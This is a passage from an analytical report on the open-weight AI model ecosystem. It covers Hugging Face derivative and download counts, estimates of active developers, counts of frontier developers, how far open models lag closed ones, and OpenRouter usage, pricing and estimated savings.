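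One tree starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 146 derivatives. Eighteen derive directly from IBM's model. Five of these are fine-tuned versions, and thirteen are quantisations, which store the weights with less precision to save memory. The other 128 derivatives all descend from two of the fine-tuned versions. The tree runs to five generations.

Quantising a model lets people run it on cheaper machines. The work mostly involves running existing software, and one person can produce a dozen versions in different sizes. The 146 derivatives of Granite therefore represent far fewer than 146 new skills, and probably far fewer than 146 developers. These conversions are growing much faster than the site as a whole. According to 华尔街见闻, the number of repositories listing GGUF, a format for running models on personal computers, rose 464% in the first seven months of 2026,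 while model repositories overall rose 21.5%.

Laufer and colleagues also tested how much models change from one generation to the next. They scored how much the wording overlapped in the models' descriptive records, which include language, licence and task. On average, two models fine-tuned from the same parent were more alike than a parent and its child, probably because developers who fine-tune models tend to make the same changes. For instance, multilingual models become English-only, and their documentation gets shorter and more often comes from a template. The comparison covers descriptions rather than behaviour, so two models with similar records may still behave quite differently.

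Licences also changed, usually to more permissive terms and sometimes in breach of the original model's licence. In chains of adapted models, those under a Llama 3 licence tend to come before those under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows almost any use. Some developers evidently drop the original owner's conditions when they adapt a model, whether or not they have the right to. This supports Schneier and Waldo's point that a scattered group of developers is hard to govern.

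Interest in any one model fades quickly. The ten largest families in the study gained derivatives slowly at first, then rapidly, and then levelled off. Hugging Face puts average engagement with a model at about six weeks. The total keeps growing partly because developers keep releasing new base models. Alibaba, for example, often releases new Qwen models. Developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day through the first seven months of 2026, according to the report that Constellation Research quotes.

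The number of derivatives also depends heavily on the definition. Hugging Face's spring report gives more than 113,000 for the Qwen family, but counting every model tagged "Qwen" raises the figure to more than 200,000.

### Whose models people download

Longpre and colleagues provide the best evidence that individuals have gained ground on companies. To reduce the effect of automatic downloads, many of their measures count only downloads made within a year of the model's creation. In their detailed sample, the share of downloads going to companies' models fell from 69% before 2023 to 37% by 2025. Over the same period, the share for unaffiliated individuals rose from 17% to 39%, and the share for community groups rose from nothing to nearly 10%. Universities stayed at about 9%.

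Longpre and colleagues date the change to the August 2022 release of Stable Diffusion, an open image-generation model that predates LLaMA. Models of its type rose from less than 1% of downloads to 20% within about a year, as thousands of people made add-ons for particular artistic styles. During this period, the share of downloads from developers outside the top twenty rose from 20% to more than 50%. The timing suggests that free weights drew these people in, and many were making things they could not have made with a closed image generator. But, as with the LLaMA leak, there is no control group, and public interest in AI was rising anyway.

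A small number of people can account for a large share of downloads. Two personal accounts, Bingsu and lllyasviel, received 5.3% and 4.7% of downloads over the whole period, together about a quarter of all downloads credited to unaffiliated users. Between August 2024 and August 2025, ten accounts received just over half of all downloads of recently created models.

The largest of these ten, lmstudio-community, took 16.4% of downloads. It converts other developers' models into formats that run well on ordinary computers and does not train base models itself. Together with two similar groups, comfy and mlx-community, it accounts for more than a fifth of downloads. Kaffee and Longpre (2025), in *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power*, argue that these intermediaries increasingly decide which models ordinary developers can use, and that one good conversion can affect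 adoption as much as a new base model.

Developers who convert models may be influential, but they don't compete with the developers of the base models. When lmstudio-community converts a Qwen model, more people can run Qwen, and Alibaba gains users without having to do the conversion itself. The converters also depend on others to keep releasing base models.

The shift towards small developers also partly reversed in 2025, when downloads became more concentrated by several standard measures. DeepSeek and Qwen took 14% of the most recent year's downloads, and China's share reached 17.1%, ahead of the United States at 15.8%. Longpre and colleagues think the pattern may be cyclical, with a new kind of model bringing in many small developers before a few companies take the lead with the next kind.

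### From three million models to active developers

The published counts allow a rough estimate of how many people regularly publish models that others use. The estimate takes four steps, each with an assumption that could be wrong.

1. Hugging Face has 3 million public models. The true number is a little higher.
2. Each account has published 3.5 models on average, which is the ratio in Osborne and colleagues (348,181 models and about 100,000 developers). The average may have risen since then, because some accounts upload in bulk, so the low case uses ten.
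3. A model counts as used if it has at least 200 downloads. On the summer 2026 figures, 14.4% of models pass, or 432,000. The low case assumes that every account with a used model has ten of them, the middle case 3.5 and the high case only one.
4. Some of these accounts have stopped publishing. The share still active in a given year is a guess: a quarter in the low case, a third in the middle case and half in the high case.

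| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public models | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Accounts that have published a model | 300,000 | 860,000 | 860,000 |
| Accounts with at least one used model | 43,000 | 120,000 | 430,000 |
| Accounts still active | 11,000 | 41,000 | 220,000 |

"Tens of thousands" is therefore a reasonable guess for the number of people who keep publishing models that somebody uses, although a couple of hundred thousand is also possible. The estimate depends heavily on the download threshold. If 45% of models have at least 200 downloads, as Longpre and colleagues found in 2025, the low and middle results triple, to roughly 34,000 and 130,000.

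A separate calculation from recent uploads gives a similar estimate. The site gained 530,000 models in the first seven months of 2026. If 14.4% of them eventually reach 200 downloads, and successful accounts published an average of 3.5 such models, then about 22,000 accounts published a useful model in that time.

These totals cover every kind of model, including ones that recognise speech, label photographs or generate images. In the detailed sample of Longpre and colleagues, models that generate text made up about 20% of downloads in 2025. If developers are split in the same proportion, the middle estimate falls to about 8,000 for text. That is close to the figure Cox gave for Llama, though Llama is only one family of models and Cox gave no method.

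The people in this estimate are also a small minority of Hugging Face's users. The site had 13 million users and 2 million models in 2025. At 3.5 models per publishing account, about 570,000 users had published a model, or 4% of the total. The other 96% may have downloaded models, used Spaces or only opened an account.

### What the counts leave out

Private work is the largest omission from the repository counts. Databricks' chief executive said at LlamaCon that Crisis Text Line, a charity that supports people in distress, uses a customised Llama to identify people at risk of self-harm. An organisation with such sensitive data has good reasons to keep its model private, as does a bank or a law firm. Hugging Face reports that more than 30% of the 500 largest American companies keep verified accounts on the site, but an account does not show how many models a company has adapted internally.

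According to 凤凰网, users created about 2 million new repositories of all kinds on Hugging Face in the first ten months of 2026. The site's public totals for models, datasets and Spaces seem to have grown by only about 1.4 million since January. Private repositories, deletions and rounding could each explain part of the difference.

Application builders are even harder to find. A start-up that pays a hosting company to run an unmodified Qwen uploads no model to Hugging Face and may never download one. Hugging Face Spaces include some of these builders' applications, but many Spaces are demonstrations rather than products. Records of paid usage are a better guide to what these businesses do.

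Other features of the data inflate the counts. One person can hold several accounts and upload the same model in ten formats. Companies can do this on a larger scale. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 model repositories in the first seven months of 2026, largely to show off their own chips. However, a single company account can represent dozens of engineers, which lowers the count of people.

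AI agents also make it harder to estimate the number of new builders from repository counts, because a repository looks the same whether an agent helped a newcomer or an experienced developer. In September 2026, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face, and agents made 6,500 Spaces that month, compared with about 3,000 in April. Some of these agents work for people who could not otherwise have trained a model or built an application, and those people are new builders. Others let an experienced developer upload five models instead of one.

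Even a complete count of developers would not show how many entered the field because of free weights. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports that the Stanford AI Index counted over 5 million AI-related projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in late 2025, up from a million in 2020. The first million projects predate LLaMA and Stable Diffusion, and some of their developers must have moved on to newer models. Other developers would have paid OpenAI for fine-tuning or built on a closed model if no free one had been available.

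A researcher could identify the newcomers by taking the accounts that first appeared after a major release and checking whether their owners had published AI work elsewhere before it. Repository counts do not include that history, and academic research shows how misleading counts can be without it. In the latest round of three leading AI conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered papers that used only closed ones by three to one. But most people who write such papers were already AI researchers and would have done some kind of research without the free weights.

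## Counts of organisations that train their own models

A Hugging Face repository may hold a model that took months to pretrain or a converted copy made in an afternoon, so counts that exclude copies are far smaller than counts of all repositories. By a generous definition, about seventeen organisations had trained models near the frontier by mid-2025. In late 2026, three or four companies lead the field.

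### Model creators on OpenRouter

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on entry, using records from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers pay to use hundreds of models through one connection. The count includes only models that developers can call through OpenRouter, which excludes most models on Hugging Face. The number of "creators", meaning organisations with at least one such model, rose from 43 in January 2025 to 85 in December. Of those 85, 75 were open-weight and 10 were closed.

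The number of open creators began to climb steeply after July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2. But the OpenRouter records also begin that month, so the timing is weak evidence that Llama 2 caused the climb. The number of closed creators has stood at ten since April 2025. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a maturing market in which new closed companies face diminishing returns. Economic theory would also predict this plateau, since free models leave a newcomer with less to charge for.

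The open total is harder to reconcile with the theory, which gives little reason to expect dozens of new model makers. However, the 75 include some companies that modify other companies' open models rather than make their own, and Demirer and colleagues do not say how many. The count is also cumulative, so it still includes creators that have stopped making models. And OpenRouter was growing fast in 2025, so some of the 42 additions may have had models before the marketplace listed them.

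Even an exact count of open creators would not show which organisations benefited from another developer's weights. Moonshot AI counts as an open creator because it released Kimi K2, and it would count as one even if it had learned nothing from any other company's weights.

Released weights had a clearer effect on the number of companies that host models and charge for access. Demirer and colleagues found 27 such companies in November 2024 and 90 in December 2025. Any company with enough chips can download an open model and sell access to it, whereas the owner of a closed model decides who may host it. Fourteen open models had at least ten hosts each, while most closed models had only one. Many hosts serve only open models. They compete hard with one another but rely on model makers for the models they sell.

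### How many train near the frontier

Other datasets count training runs that use more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Epoch AI classes a model as "large-scale" above 10²³ operations. It also tracks models above 10²⁵, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risks". A run of 10²³ operations would cost between $120,000 and $560,000 at the chip prices and efficiency that Denain and Wu assumed for Chinese developers, which plenty of start-ups and universities could afford. A run of 10²⁵ operations would cost between $12 million and $56 million on the same assumptions.

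Epoch AI defines a "frontier" model as one that was among the top five by training computation when it was released. This definition adjusts as training budgets rise, but it is a poor way to count entrants because the number of places in the top five is fixed.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, not counting fine-tuned versions separately. They came from 12 developers. OpenAI had eight, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, xAI, Mistral, Z.ai and Inflection had two each, and ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia and Saudi Aramco had one each. Three developers (OpenAI, Google and Inflection) had announced such a model by the end of 2023, eleven by the end of 2024 and twelve by mid-2025. The count includes Inflection, although most of its staff left for Microsoft in March 2024.

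Many of these figures are estimates because developers disclose little. Where Epoch AI had no training details, it often estimated training compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, the method gives 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations rather than the true 7.9 × 10²⁴, which would wrongly place the model above the threshold. Epoch AI names 22 more models that may have exceeded it.

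A bigger problem is that the list leaves out DeepSeek and Moonshot, which compete near the frontier with much smaller training runs. In later data, Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's GPT-5 about eleven times as many, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025 and Kimi K2.5 reached 148 in January 2026.

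Counting by performance produces a different list. The website LMArena ranks models by having people vote between two anonymous answers to the same question. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, used LMArena's top 50 models of August 2025 to choose which developers to study, and names twelve that make their own models. Only seven of these appear on Epoch AI's list.

| | Developers |
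|---|---|
| On both lists | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Z.ai |
| Above 10²⁵ operations only | ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia, Inflection, Saudi Aramco |
| LMArena top 50 only | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax, Tencent |

Together the lists contain seventeen developers, of which eight are Chinese, seven American, one French and one Saudi. The five that appear only on the performance list are all Chinese, and all have released weights. A regulator relying on the computing threshold would have missed most of the companies behind the strongest open-weight models.

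A broader dataset shows no growth in the number of notable models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses Epoch AI's hand-picked list of models that advanced the state of the art, are historically significant or are highly cited. The list has 119 models for 2023, 98 for 2024 and 95 for 2025, although uploads to Hugging Face have tripled since 2023.

American organisations contributed to 50 of the 95 models from 2025 and Chinese ones to 30. South Korea had five, and Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong had one each. A model with authors in two countries counts for both. Industry alone produced 87 of the models, and OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together accounted for 42. The most common form of release was access through the owner's service (45 models), followed by open weights with no restrictions on use.

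These are counts of models, so they could fall while the number of makers rose. Lambert's timeline of key releases gives a rough guide to the number of open-weight makers. It includes two companies in 2023 (Meta and Mistral), two in 2024 (Meta and DeepSeek), six in 2025 (DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai and OpenAI), and two from January to October 2026 (Z.ai and Moonshot). The selection reflects one expert's judgement, but it suggests that several companies entered in 2025 and fewer kept up afterwards.

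Fewer developers still make the most capable models. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on September 1 the top four models on a different index were closed and the next four were open. Interconnects counts four substantial providers of closed models and many more makers of open ones, and says that developers' use of open models is "brutally concentrated" on a few of them.

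### How far the best open models lag

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated this from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The method finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored as high as the open model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model on December 3, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

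The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the other 29 days passed before Raschka did the calculation. On the day of release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025 and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026. The lag did not narrow steadily across these releases.

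Epoch AI calculated how far open models lagged behind closed ones on every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, so that its estimate wouldn't depend on a single date. The average lag was four months, compared with three for January 2023 to October 2025. Because benchmark scores are noisy, Epoch AI resamples them many times and uses a lenient rule, under which an open model has caught up with a closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher, the average lag rises to six months.

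The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the leading open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October 2026, scored about as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Other measures of the lag vary widely.

| Measure | Open models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, many benchmarks | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 3 months |
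| Epoch AI, many benchmarks | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Mozilla, length of task completed | Several, to September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Barry, cybersecurity | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, furniture assembly from photographs | Several, September 2026 | About 7 months |

The cybersecurity figure predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so it differs from Raschka's partly because the two compare different models at different times. The subject also matters, but cybersecurity has not always been the weaker area for open-weight models. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cybersecurity it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February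 2026, a lag of four months.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model and also found it level with Opus 4.6 on narrow cybersecurity tasks, but only with Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer simulated attacks. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open models. It also reports that in April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cybersecurity it had seen. GLM-5.3 had probably caught up with the models released just before that jump, since six to seven months before Barry's analysis was March or April. An open model will look further behind after closed models make a large jump than after they make a small improvement.

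*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to public tests, and warns that its own estimate of the lag may therefore be too low. The choice of tests also has to change over time, because old ones become so easy that they no longer distinguish the leading models. SemiAnalysis, a research company, therefore divides the history into eras and compares models on the benchmarks that mattered in each.

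All these measures compare released models, but the leading closed companies have better unreleased ones, so open models are further behind what those companies can use internally. The estimates also describe only the best open model at a given time, which usually comes from one of a handful of companies. The best American open model in December, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by Raschka's method, and most of the 75 creators of open models on OpenRouter are presumably much further behind.

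### Learning from a release and building on one

A company can use another developer's release by studying the published methods and training its own model from scratch, or by starting from the released weights.

DeepSeek's first language model, from 2023, largely followed the architecture of Meta's LLaMA, but DeepSeek gathered its own data and trained its own weights. Moonshot later did something similar with Kimi K2, which it pretrained itself using an architecture that resembles DeepSeek-V3's. Both companies are now serious competitors to the developers they learned from, and neither depends on further releases from those developers.

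Released weights probably did not make the difference in either case, because developers can copy a design from a paper. According to Björkegren, when Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023, it shared the code and training details openly but offered the weights only to approved researchers. A competitor could have learned the design even if the weights had never leaked. Having the weights does let engineers check that a design works as described and compare their own model with it, which may save them some experiments.

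DeepSeek has also worked from other companies' weights. In January 2025, alongside its reasoning model R1, it released several smaller models that it made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. CodeSOTA, a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores for two of them. On 500 mathematics problems, the Llama-based model with 70 billion weights scored 94.5% and the Qwen-based model with 32 billion scored 94.3%, compared with 97.3% for R1, which has 671 billion. On a programming test, the Llama-based model scored 65.2%, the Qwen-based model 62.1% and R1 65.9%.

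DeepSeek was already a competitor before it made these distilled models, and making them did not leave it dependent on Meta or Alibaba. If both companies had stopped releasing weights, DeepSeek would have lost only a sideline. A start-up with no base model of its own could use the same technique to produce a model nearly as good as R1 at mathematics, but it would depend on other companies for the newer base model and newer teacher that its next product would need.

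Some organisations have built a business on derivatives of other labs' open models. Björkegren excluded labs that mostly produce such derivatives from the study, which implies that a few of them had made models good enough for LMArena's top 50. These labs compete for customers with the owner of the base model while depending on that owner for the next generation. They add competition in the market for finished models but do not increase the number of companies that can make a base model.

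Public institutions can become model developers without either kind of dependence. Mozilla describes a Swiss consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. The consortium counts as a new developer under any definition, though not one near the frontier. It was able to enter mainly because it had access to public computing, which most newcomers lack.

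### Chips, money, data and staff

Releasing a model's weights does not relieve a shortage of chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Chinese companies nevertheless make most of the leading open-weight models, partly by using smaller training runs and partly by renting chips abroad.

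Moonshot is one developer that is vulnerable to losing access to data centres. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot relies on overseas data centres. The company reportedly expects that losing them entirely would double the time between its major releases to a year or more. With the lag at about three months, waiting that long between releases could put Moonshot well behind the frontier. Even with access to every open model, it would still need data centres to train the next Kimi.

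A new developer can train a large model without owning the chips. When Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, it looked hardest at seven companies known to have enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. Six of the twelve developers it found were not among the seven. Anthropic, Mistral and Inflection, for example, were start-ups that raised money and used computing from larger companies. Microsoft, one of the seven, had no model on the list despite having a great many chips.

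Money is the more general limit, and the amount needed keeps rising. Anthropic's chief executive has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, cost "a few $10M's to train". On the same assumptions as before, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost $120 million to $560 million, and Epoch AI estimates that xAI and Anthropic had both passed that size by mid-2025. Experiments and failed runs add to that cost. A company that aims only to match the previous year's best models can spend much less, as DeepSeek and Moonshot have shown, but it will then be selling its model while several other developers may be giving away comparable ones.

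Developers publish little that would help a newcomer assemble training data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Stanford HAI found that 80 of the 95 notable models in 2025 came without their training code. Skill can make up for some of a newcomer's disadvantage. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, achieves results comparable to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer weights, and attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of the data. The institute publishes OLMo's data and methods, so a newcomer could learn how it was done.

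There is less evidence on staff. Demirer and colleagues list expertise, data and computing among the limits on competition between closed developers, but they do not measure expertise. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. This probably makes hiring harder for American newcomers and easier for those elsewhere.

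### Companies that stopped or resumed releasing weights

OpenAI has twice changed its policy on releasing weights. It released the weights of its first language model, GPT-1, and then released GPT-2 in stages, smallest version first, because it feared that people would use the full model for influence campaigns. From GPT-3 onwards it kept its weights private. Björkegren notes that observers offered a less flattering explanation, that the secrecy began just as the models became commercially useful. In August 2025 OpenAI released weights again, for gpt-oss-120b. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a closed model that scores nine points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

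When LLaMA's weights leaked on March 3, 2023, Meta at first tried to have the copies taken down. It released Llama 2 for anyone to download that July and then became the best-known advocate of open weights. But in April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Epoch AI's index put Muse Spark at 155, within three points of the leader, while the best open-weight model that month, Kimi K2.6, scored 152. Meta stopped releasing its best weights at about the time they became most valuable, as one would expect from Habibi's finding about incentives near the frontier.

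The change did not last. By October, Lambert was listing Muse Spark Open among the models with downloadable weights. Mozilla wrote in September that a major American lab had returned to open weights in the previous six weeks, and probably meant Meta.

Other companies release the weights of some models and keep others closed. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3-235B in April 2025, but in September it offered the larger Qwen3-Max only through its own service. Google keeps Gemini closed and releases the smaller Gemma models. Amazon moved towards openness by releasing the weights of Ergo on December 1, 2026. Azoulay and colleagues predicted that the supply of free models would depend on technology giants, and Amazon's release fits that prediction better than Moonshot's success does.

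None of these decisions changed the number of companies that can pretrain a frontier model. Meta made models before, during and after the months when it kept Muse Spark's weights private. The companies affected were those that had built products on Llama. They could keep using the old weights, switch to a Chinese model or start paying for a closed one.

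## Evidence from prices, usage and investors

An organisation that trains its own model competes with OpenAI only if customers use that model, or if OpenAI has to cut its prices to keep them. Open models account for about a third of the work that people give to AI but only 4% of the revenue, according to Mozilla's announcement of its 2026 report.

### Where the third and the 4% come from

Both numbers describe the OpenRouter marketplace, but they come from different months. The one-third figure is a share of tokens, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Mozilla's State of Open Source AI report* (2026). *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), which analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens, similarly found that open-weight models had reached about a third of token use by late 2025. However, closed models from outside China averaged 70% over the thirteen months studied.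 The study's five authors all work for OpenRouter or for Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenRouter.

The 4% figure matches an estimate for May to September 2025 in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Nagle and Yue could not see what customers paid, so they estimated revenue by multiplying each model's tokens by the lowest price any host charged. Open models had 4.18% of this estimated revenue. Their share of tokens in the same months was 20.67%, not a third. The Open Source Initiative, citing the same Mozilla report, correctly pairs the 4% with 20%.

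The mismatch makes open models appear to have earned less per token than they did. Their average price was about 16% of the closed models' price, so a third of the tokens would bring in about 7% of the revenue, not 4%.

The "revenue" is what customers pay to whoever runs the model, so when a hosting company serves Llama, Meta may receive none of it. Tokens are also a poor unit of work, because a thousand tokens of role-play count the same as a thousand tokens of working code. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers on OpenRouter favour models near the frontier, while people use much weaker ones for role-play and translation.

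The third is also out of date. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) reports that Chinese open models alone passed 50% of OpenRouter usage in 2026. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz) puts the share of all open-weight models at 69% of tokens in a mid-2026 snapshot. In August, eight of the ten most used models had open weights, and Mozilla notes that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. If open models still cost 16% as much as closed ones, a 69% share of tokens would give them about a quarter of the revenue.

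Asplund also estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60% as customers moved to cheaper models. OpenRouter charges a roughly fixed percentage, so its customers must have paid about 60% less per token too. However, the estimates are rough. Asplund estimates that token volume has nearly tripled since March. Combined with a 60% fall in revenue per token, that would raise total revenue by only a fifth, yet Asplund also estimates that revenue is growing by 29% a month.

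### Why three companies can still have 88% of enterprise usage

Large companies buy differently. In its annual report on business use of AI (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimates that three developers receive 88% of what enterprises spend on language models, with 40% going to Anthropic, 27% to OpenAI and 21% to Google. In November 2025, an independent research firm asked 495 decision-makers at American companies what share of their AI work used each model. Menlo weighted the answers by the size of each company's usage and checked them against published financial results. Menlo has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter.

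Open models had 11% of this market, down from 19% a year earlier, and Chinese open models had 1%. Tully and colleagues link the fall to Llama, the open model enterprises use most, which had not had a major release since April 2025.

The 88% figure approximates a share of spending, while the one-third figure is a share of tokens, so the two do not conflict. Open models' share of spending was higher among Menlo's enterprises (11%) than on OpenRouter (4%), but the methods differ too much to draw any conclusion from the gap.

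| Source | What it measures | Open models' share |
|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue, May to September 2025 | OpenRouter spending | 4% |
| Nagle and Yue, May to September 2025 | OpenRouter tokens | 21% |
| Demirer and colleagues, to December 2025 | OpenRouter tokens | Under 30% |
| Aubakirova and colleagues, late 2025 | OpenRouter tokens | About a third |
| Tunguz, mid-2026 | OpenRouter tokens | 69% |
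| Tully and colleagues, November 2025 | Spending by American enterprises | 11% |

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes OpenRouter's customers as the part of the market most sensitive to price and capability. They are application developers who want to be able to switch. OpenRouter's traffic does not come from large enterprises with negotiated contracts or from the model companies' own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles around 1% of the market or less. A new model maker can win customers there quickly, but that is weak evidence about whether a large enterprise, such as a bank, would leave OpenAI.

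Most enterprises stay with the same model provider. National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) reports that in an earlier Menlo survey, from mid-2025, only 11% of teams had changed provider in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same company. Demirer and colleagues found that even on OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud, most firms using several models sent more than 90% of their usage to one of them.

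OpenAI's share of the enterprise market fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. OpenAI therefore faced serious competition, but the companies that gained the most share sell closed models.

### Whether free models push prices down

Open models are much cheaper on average than closed ones. Nagle and Yue estimate that in summer 2025, customers on OpenRouter paid about $0.23 per million tokens for open models and $1.86 for closed ones. Demirer and colleagues compared models with similar benchmark scores and found that the open ones cost about 90% less.

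Competition between hosts accounts for much of the gap. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five channels sold Claude Sonnet 4 at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. Among open models, those with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

The cheapest host of an open model may not be selling quite the same product as its competitors. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested six open models across competing hosts. Higher-priced hosts were consistently faster, but price did not reliably predict quality or availability. One host's version of a model performed nearly normally on knowledge questions but failed badly on multi-step reasoning. Customers who want a reliable service have to test the hosts themselves, and listed prices don't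 include that expense.

The price gap has also narrowed among the most capable models. DeepSeek R1 launched in January 2025 at $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. Moonshot's Kimi K3 launched in July 2026 at $15, compared with $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $50 for Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 also needs more tokens to reach an answer. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* puts the cost of running the same set of tests at $2,437 for Kimi K3, $3,443 for Sol and $5,631 for Fable 5. Kimi K3 was therefore 29% cheaper to run than Sol, although its output price was 50% lower. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla calls the first increase in an open model's list price.

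Other hosts can normally undercut the maker of an open model once they have the weights. Kimi K3's licence makes this harder for larger hosts. A company can use such a licence to publish its weights and still keep some control over the price.

The evidence does not show that closed companies charge less because of open models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) provides the most direct evidence, reporting that closed competitors cut their prices after each major open release. But the price of a given level of capability has been falling fast throughout, so a price cut would follow soon after almost any date. Demirer and colleagues found that a model as good as the best of 2023 now costs about a thousandth as much. Nagle and Yue found that prices within each family of models barely moved during the five months they studied. They think open models probably hold closed prices down, but they did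 not test this.

Companies with closed models mostly compete by launching new models, some of them very cheap. Nagle and Yue looked for closed replacements for the open models in their data, and many of those they found cost less than the most popular closed models. One example is Google's Gemini Flash Lite series. Google may have launched these cheaper models in response to open models, to OpenAI, or to falling costs.

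*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* also reports that the market for running models has become less concentrated, and treats this as a reason for less urgency about antitrust action. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which sums the squares of companies' percentage market shares, fell from 4,558 to 2,086. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal companies score 1,000. But 2,086 is still about the score of five equal companies, and Menlo's enterprise market shares for 2025 give a score of about 2,800.

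### The estimated saving of $20 billion to $48 billion a year

Customers could save a lot by switching to cheaper open models, and Nagle and Yue estimated how much. Open models in their data averaged about 90% of the closed models' score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and some scored higher than popular closed models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was used far more than Alibaba's Qwen 235B, even though it scored 67% to Qwen's 75% and cost $2.00 per million tokens to Qwen's $0.18.

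Their calculation has three steps:

1. For each closed model in each week of summer 2025, they looked for an open model that scored higher on a benchmark and cost less.
2. Where one existed, they moved all of the closed model's usage to it and calculated the saving. They repeated this with four benchmarks and three rules for choosing among open models. Customers would have saved between 57% and 80% of the $49 million spent on OpenRouter in those 14 weeks.
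3. They applied these percentages to three estimates of the whole market in 2025: $35.1 billion, $42.7 billion and $60.4 billion.

The combinations range from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion a year. Nagle and Yue prefer $24.8 billion, which is the median saving of 70.6% applied to the smallest market.

The third step is the weakest. OpenRouter's sales for 2025 were about $182 million, so each dollar spent there represents between $190 and $330 spent elsewhere. The $35.1 billion is also a projection from Menlo's figures for the first half of the year. Menlo's December report put enterprise spending on model access for all of 2025 at only $12.5 billion, excluding what companies paid cloud providers to host models. With that figure, the median saving would be $8.8 billion.

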